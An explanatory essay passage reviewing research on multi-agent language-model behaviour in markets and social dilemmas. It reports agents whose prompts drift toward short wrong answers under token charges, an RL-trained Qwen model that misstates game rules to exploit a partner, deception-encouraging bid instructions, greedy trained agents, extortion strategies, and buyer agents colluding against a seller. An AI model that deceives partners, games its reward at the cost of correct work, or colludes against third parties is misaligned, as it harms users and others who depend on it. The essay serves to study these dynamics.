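Ying and colleagues also tested instructions developed in one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all nine with instructions that encouraged deception and 67% with instructions that encouraged honesty, compared with 11% to 22% for the original agents. The deceptive instructions transferred better, but because the honest instructions also helped, much of the improvement may have come from learning to write a persuasive bid.

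### Selection without feedback

An agent that reflects on a lost contract may work out what the client wants to hear. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cannot do this, because they have no memory and never learn how the market pays or whether an answer was right.

Each market has twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. They solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer it submits. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Economy of Minds also copied successful agents, but it rewarded them for completing the task.

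One market fines agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another has no fine for mistakes but charges agents 1 unit for every *token* (a short piece of text) they write. For comparison, a third population has no payments, and the procedure replaces two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| | Accuracy: first round | Accuracy: last round | Tokens: first round | Tokens: last round |
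|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in round 5, while one that used 160 lost 60 a round and survived until round 17. Prompts that produced short answers therefore stayed in the population longer, even if the answers were wrong. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator".

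Accuracy fell because the model usually needs to write out its working to get these problems right. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. This is a form of Goodhart's law, since the market rewarded short answers when a user would want correct ones.

The population without payments helps separate the effects of selection from those of rewording. Its prompts drifted towards longer and more accurate work, though the change was not statistically significant. Charging for tokens moved prompts in the opposite direction, towards shorter work, which is good evidence that selection caused that change. Where mistakes cost money, rewording alone may explain part of the rise in accuracy.

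Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that a population of agents can stop doing useful work without any agent planning it. An inspector would have found no scheming in the agents' reasoning. The experiment is not evidence of sabotage, because the agents could not talk, trade or interfere with each other. A single agent optimised for the same payments could have developed the same fault.

### Training that makes agents greedy

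Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two other *social dilemmas*, which are games with the same conflict of incentives.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which agent values the coins more, so they need to exchange messages before each asks for a number of coins. Their combined score is highest when the agent that values the coins more gets them all. If both ask for all ten, they get five each.

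Suppose the agents report their hands honestly and are equally likely to have the higher one. A sharing agent asks for all the coins when it values them more and for none otherwise, while a greedy agent always asks for all of them. The table shows the agent's average points per round.

| | Partner shares | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 50 | 25 |
| Agent is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

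A greedy agent raises its own average by only 2.5 points, whatever its partner does, but lowers its partner's by 25. Two greedy agents therefore average 27.5 points each, instead of the 50 they would average if neither were greedy.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play against itself, with each player's reward equal to its own points. All of them ended up greedy in all three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model started out earning more than greedy players would and lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

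This result is better evidence of conflict between components than the debate, because the models became greedier as training changed their weights in response to rewards, without anyone telling them that only one would survive. It also shows that the cooperative habits a language model learns from human text and earlier training may not last through further training on its own score.

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano. It sometimes misstated which hand beat which, then proposed a split in its own favour, which GPT-5 nano accepted. They ran this test only once because of its cost, so it shows that such exploitation is possible but not how reliably it develops.

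### Rewarding an agent for reciprocity

A simple remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both agents' points. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way achieved the highest possible joint score when paired with each other, as the theory of aligned rewards predicts. But greedy agents easily exploited them. In the table above, a sharing agent with a greedy partner gets 25 points while its partner gets 52.5. A shared reward may be enough when one designer trains every agent, but it leaves those agents open to exploitation by agents trained elsewhere.

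Piche and colleagues therefore used a method called *Advantage Alignment*, which considers what an action does for the partner and how the game has gone so far. Leaving out discounts for time, it weights each action by

A + βSB,

where A is how much better than usual the agent does after the action, and B is the same for its partner. S is the total of A over earlier rounds, and β sets how much the partner matters. Training makes an action more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

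Suppose sharing leaves an agent 1 point worse off than usual and its partner 4 points better off, and β is 1. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and S is 0.5, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so training encourages sharing. If they went badly and S is −0.5, the weight is −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only if earlier rounds went well for the agent itself.

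In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents shared with cooperative partners and with copies of themselves, but almost always refused to share with greedy ones. In a version without messages, they reached about 86% of the score for full cooperation, but a single selfish move by the partner could end cooperation permanently, so a partner's mistake might do as much harm as a deliberate betrayal.

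The method maximised the average reward in six of eight training runs. Piche and colleagues then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against the six successful Trust-and-Split agents. The new agents learned to cooperate because they could not get more reward by being greedy. This is encouraging, but the test left out the two runs that failed, and all the games had only two players.

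### Learning from varied partners

Cooperation can also develop when each agent optimises only its own reward, provided it trains with sufficiently varied partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had its own fixed probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The agent had to infer from play which type of partner it faced.

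Agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They defected when they trained only against one other learner, or when the researchers told them at the start who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through *extortion*, in which a player makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the benefit. In the version of the game that Piche and colleagues used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.8 points, while the extortioner averages 3.8. The partner still does better than if it always defected, which would get it 1 point.

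Weis and colleagues tested each step of this explanation:

1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to work out a partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. The researchers stopped that agent's training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then through changes to their weights.

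A partner can therefore put pressure on an agent that adapts, and when both adapt, each can pressure the other. Agents that are told who their partners are don't need to learn to adapt in this way, which may be why cooperation disappeared.

Not every kind of variety among opponents helps. Piche and colleagues used earlier versions of the agent as opponents in half of their Advantage Alignment games, but doing the same with ordinary reinforcement learning made no noticeable difference. Earlier versions of an agent may be too similar to it to make it adapt. Weis and colleagues' programs, by contrast, covered the whole range of simple strategies, including ones that no trained agent would have used.

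Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could apply the idea by training agents with partners that have different prompts, weights or strategies. The suggestion is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it in this work. Their agents were small networks that learned only the prisoner's dilemma, although VentureBeat describes them as language models. A language model has many more ways to cooperate or cheat, and nobody could list all its possible strategies the way Weis and colleagues did for their programs.

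### Cooperation at a seller's expense

Prompts can produce cooperation as well as conflict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and bid 0.5, each gets half of it and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9.

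When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the selfish equilibrium. They lowered their bids together and reached the best joint result when the prompt explained why lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. This second prompt practically gave them the strategy, so their success doesn't show that they would have found it themselves.

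An earlier Gemini model was among those that boasted most in Ma and colleagues' debate. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that prompts can push agents strongly in either direction. Conflict that comes only from a prompt may disappear when a developer rewrites the prompt. The greed that Piche and colleagues found is in the models' weights, though, and the short answers in the simulated market would probably return after a rewrite as long as agents had to pay for tokens.

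Yao and colleagues also studied a *Cournot game*, in which each agent chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. In their version, two agents buy a good that is worth 15 per unit to each of them, and its price equals the total quantity they buy. An agent that buys x units when the other buys y therefore makes

x(15 − x − y).

At the selfish equilibrium, each agent buys 5 units and makes a profit of 25. In one run, both agents began there. One cut its purchases to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were buying 3.75 units, each making a profit of about 28.1. When the researchers made one agent buy 5.625 units, the other raised its purchases to 5, then went back to 3.75 after the first agent cut its purchases to 2.5.

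The agents did not always cooperate. In a ten-round game, an agent raised its purchases to 4.5 units in the ninth round and 5.25 in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Agents with very different valuations played selfishly. Larger groups also failed to cooperate if each agent saw only the total quantity, even though an agent needs only that total to calculate its own profit.

Yao and colleagues call the outcome with 3.75 units each the social optimum, but they count only the buyers' profits. At the selfish equilibrium, the seller sells 10 units at a price of 10 and receives 100. When the buyers cooperate, it sells 7.5 units at 7.5 and receives about 56. If the global objective includes the seller, the buyers' cooperation is collusion, and training the agents to cooperate more reliably would make the problem worse. Cooperation can also be a problem outside simulated markets.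 In a 2026 security incident, a large group of agents coordinated rather than fighting each other.
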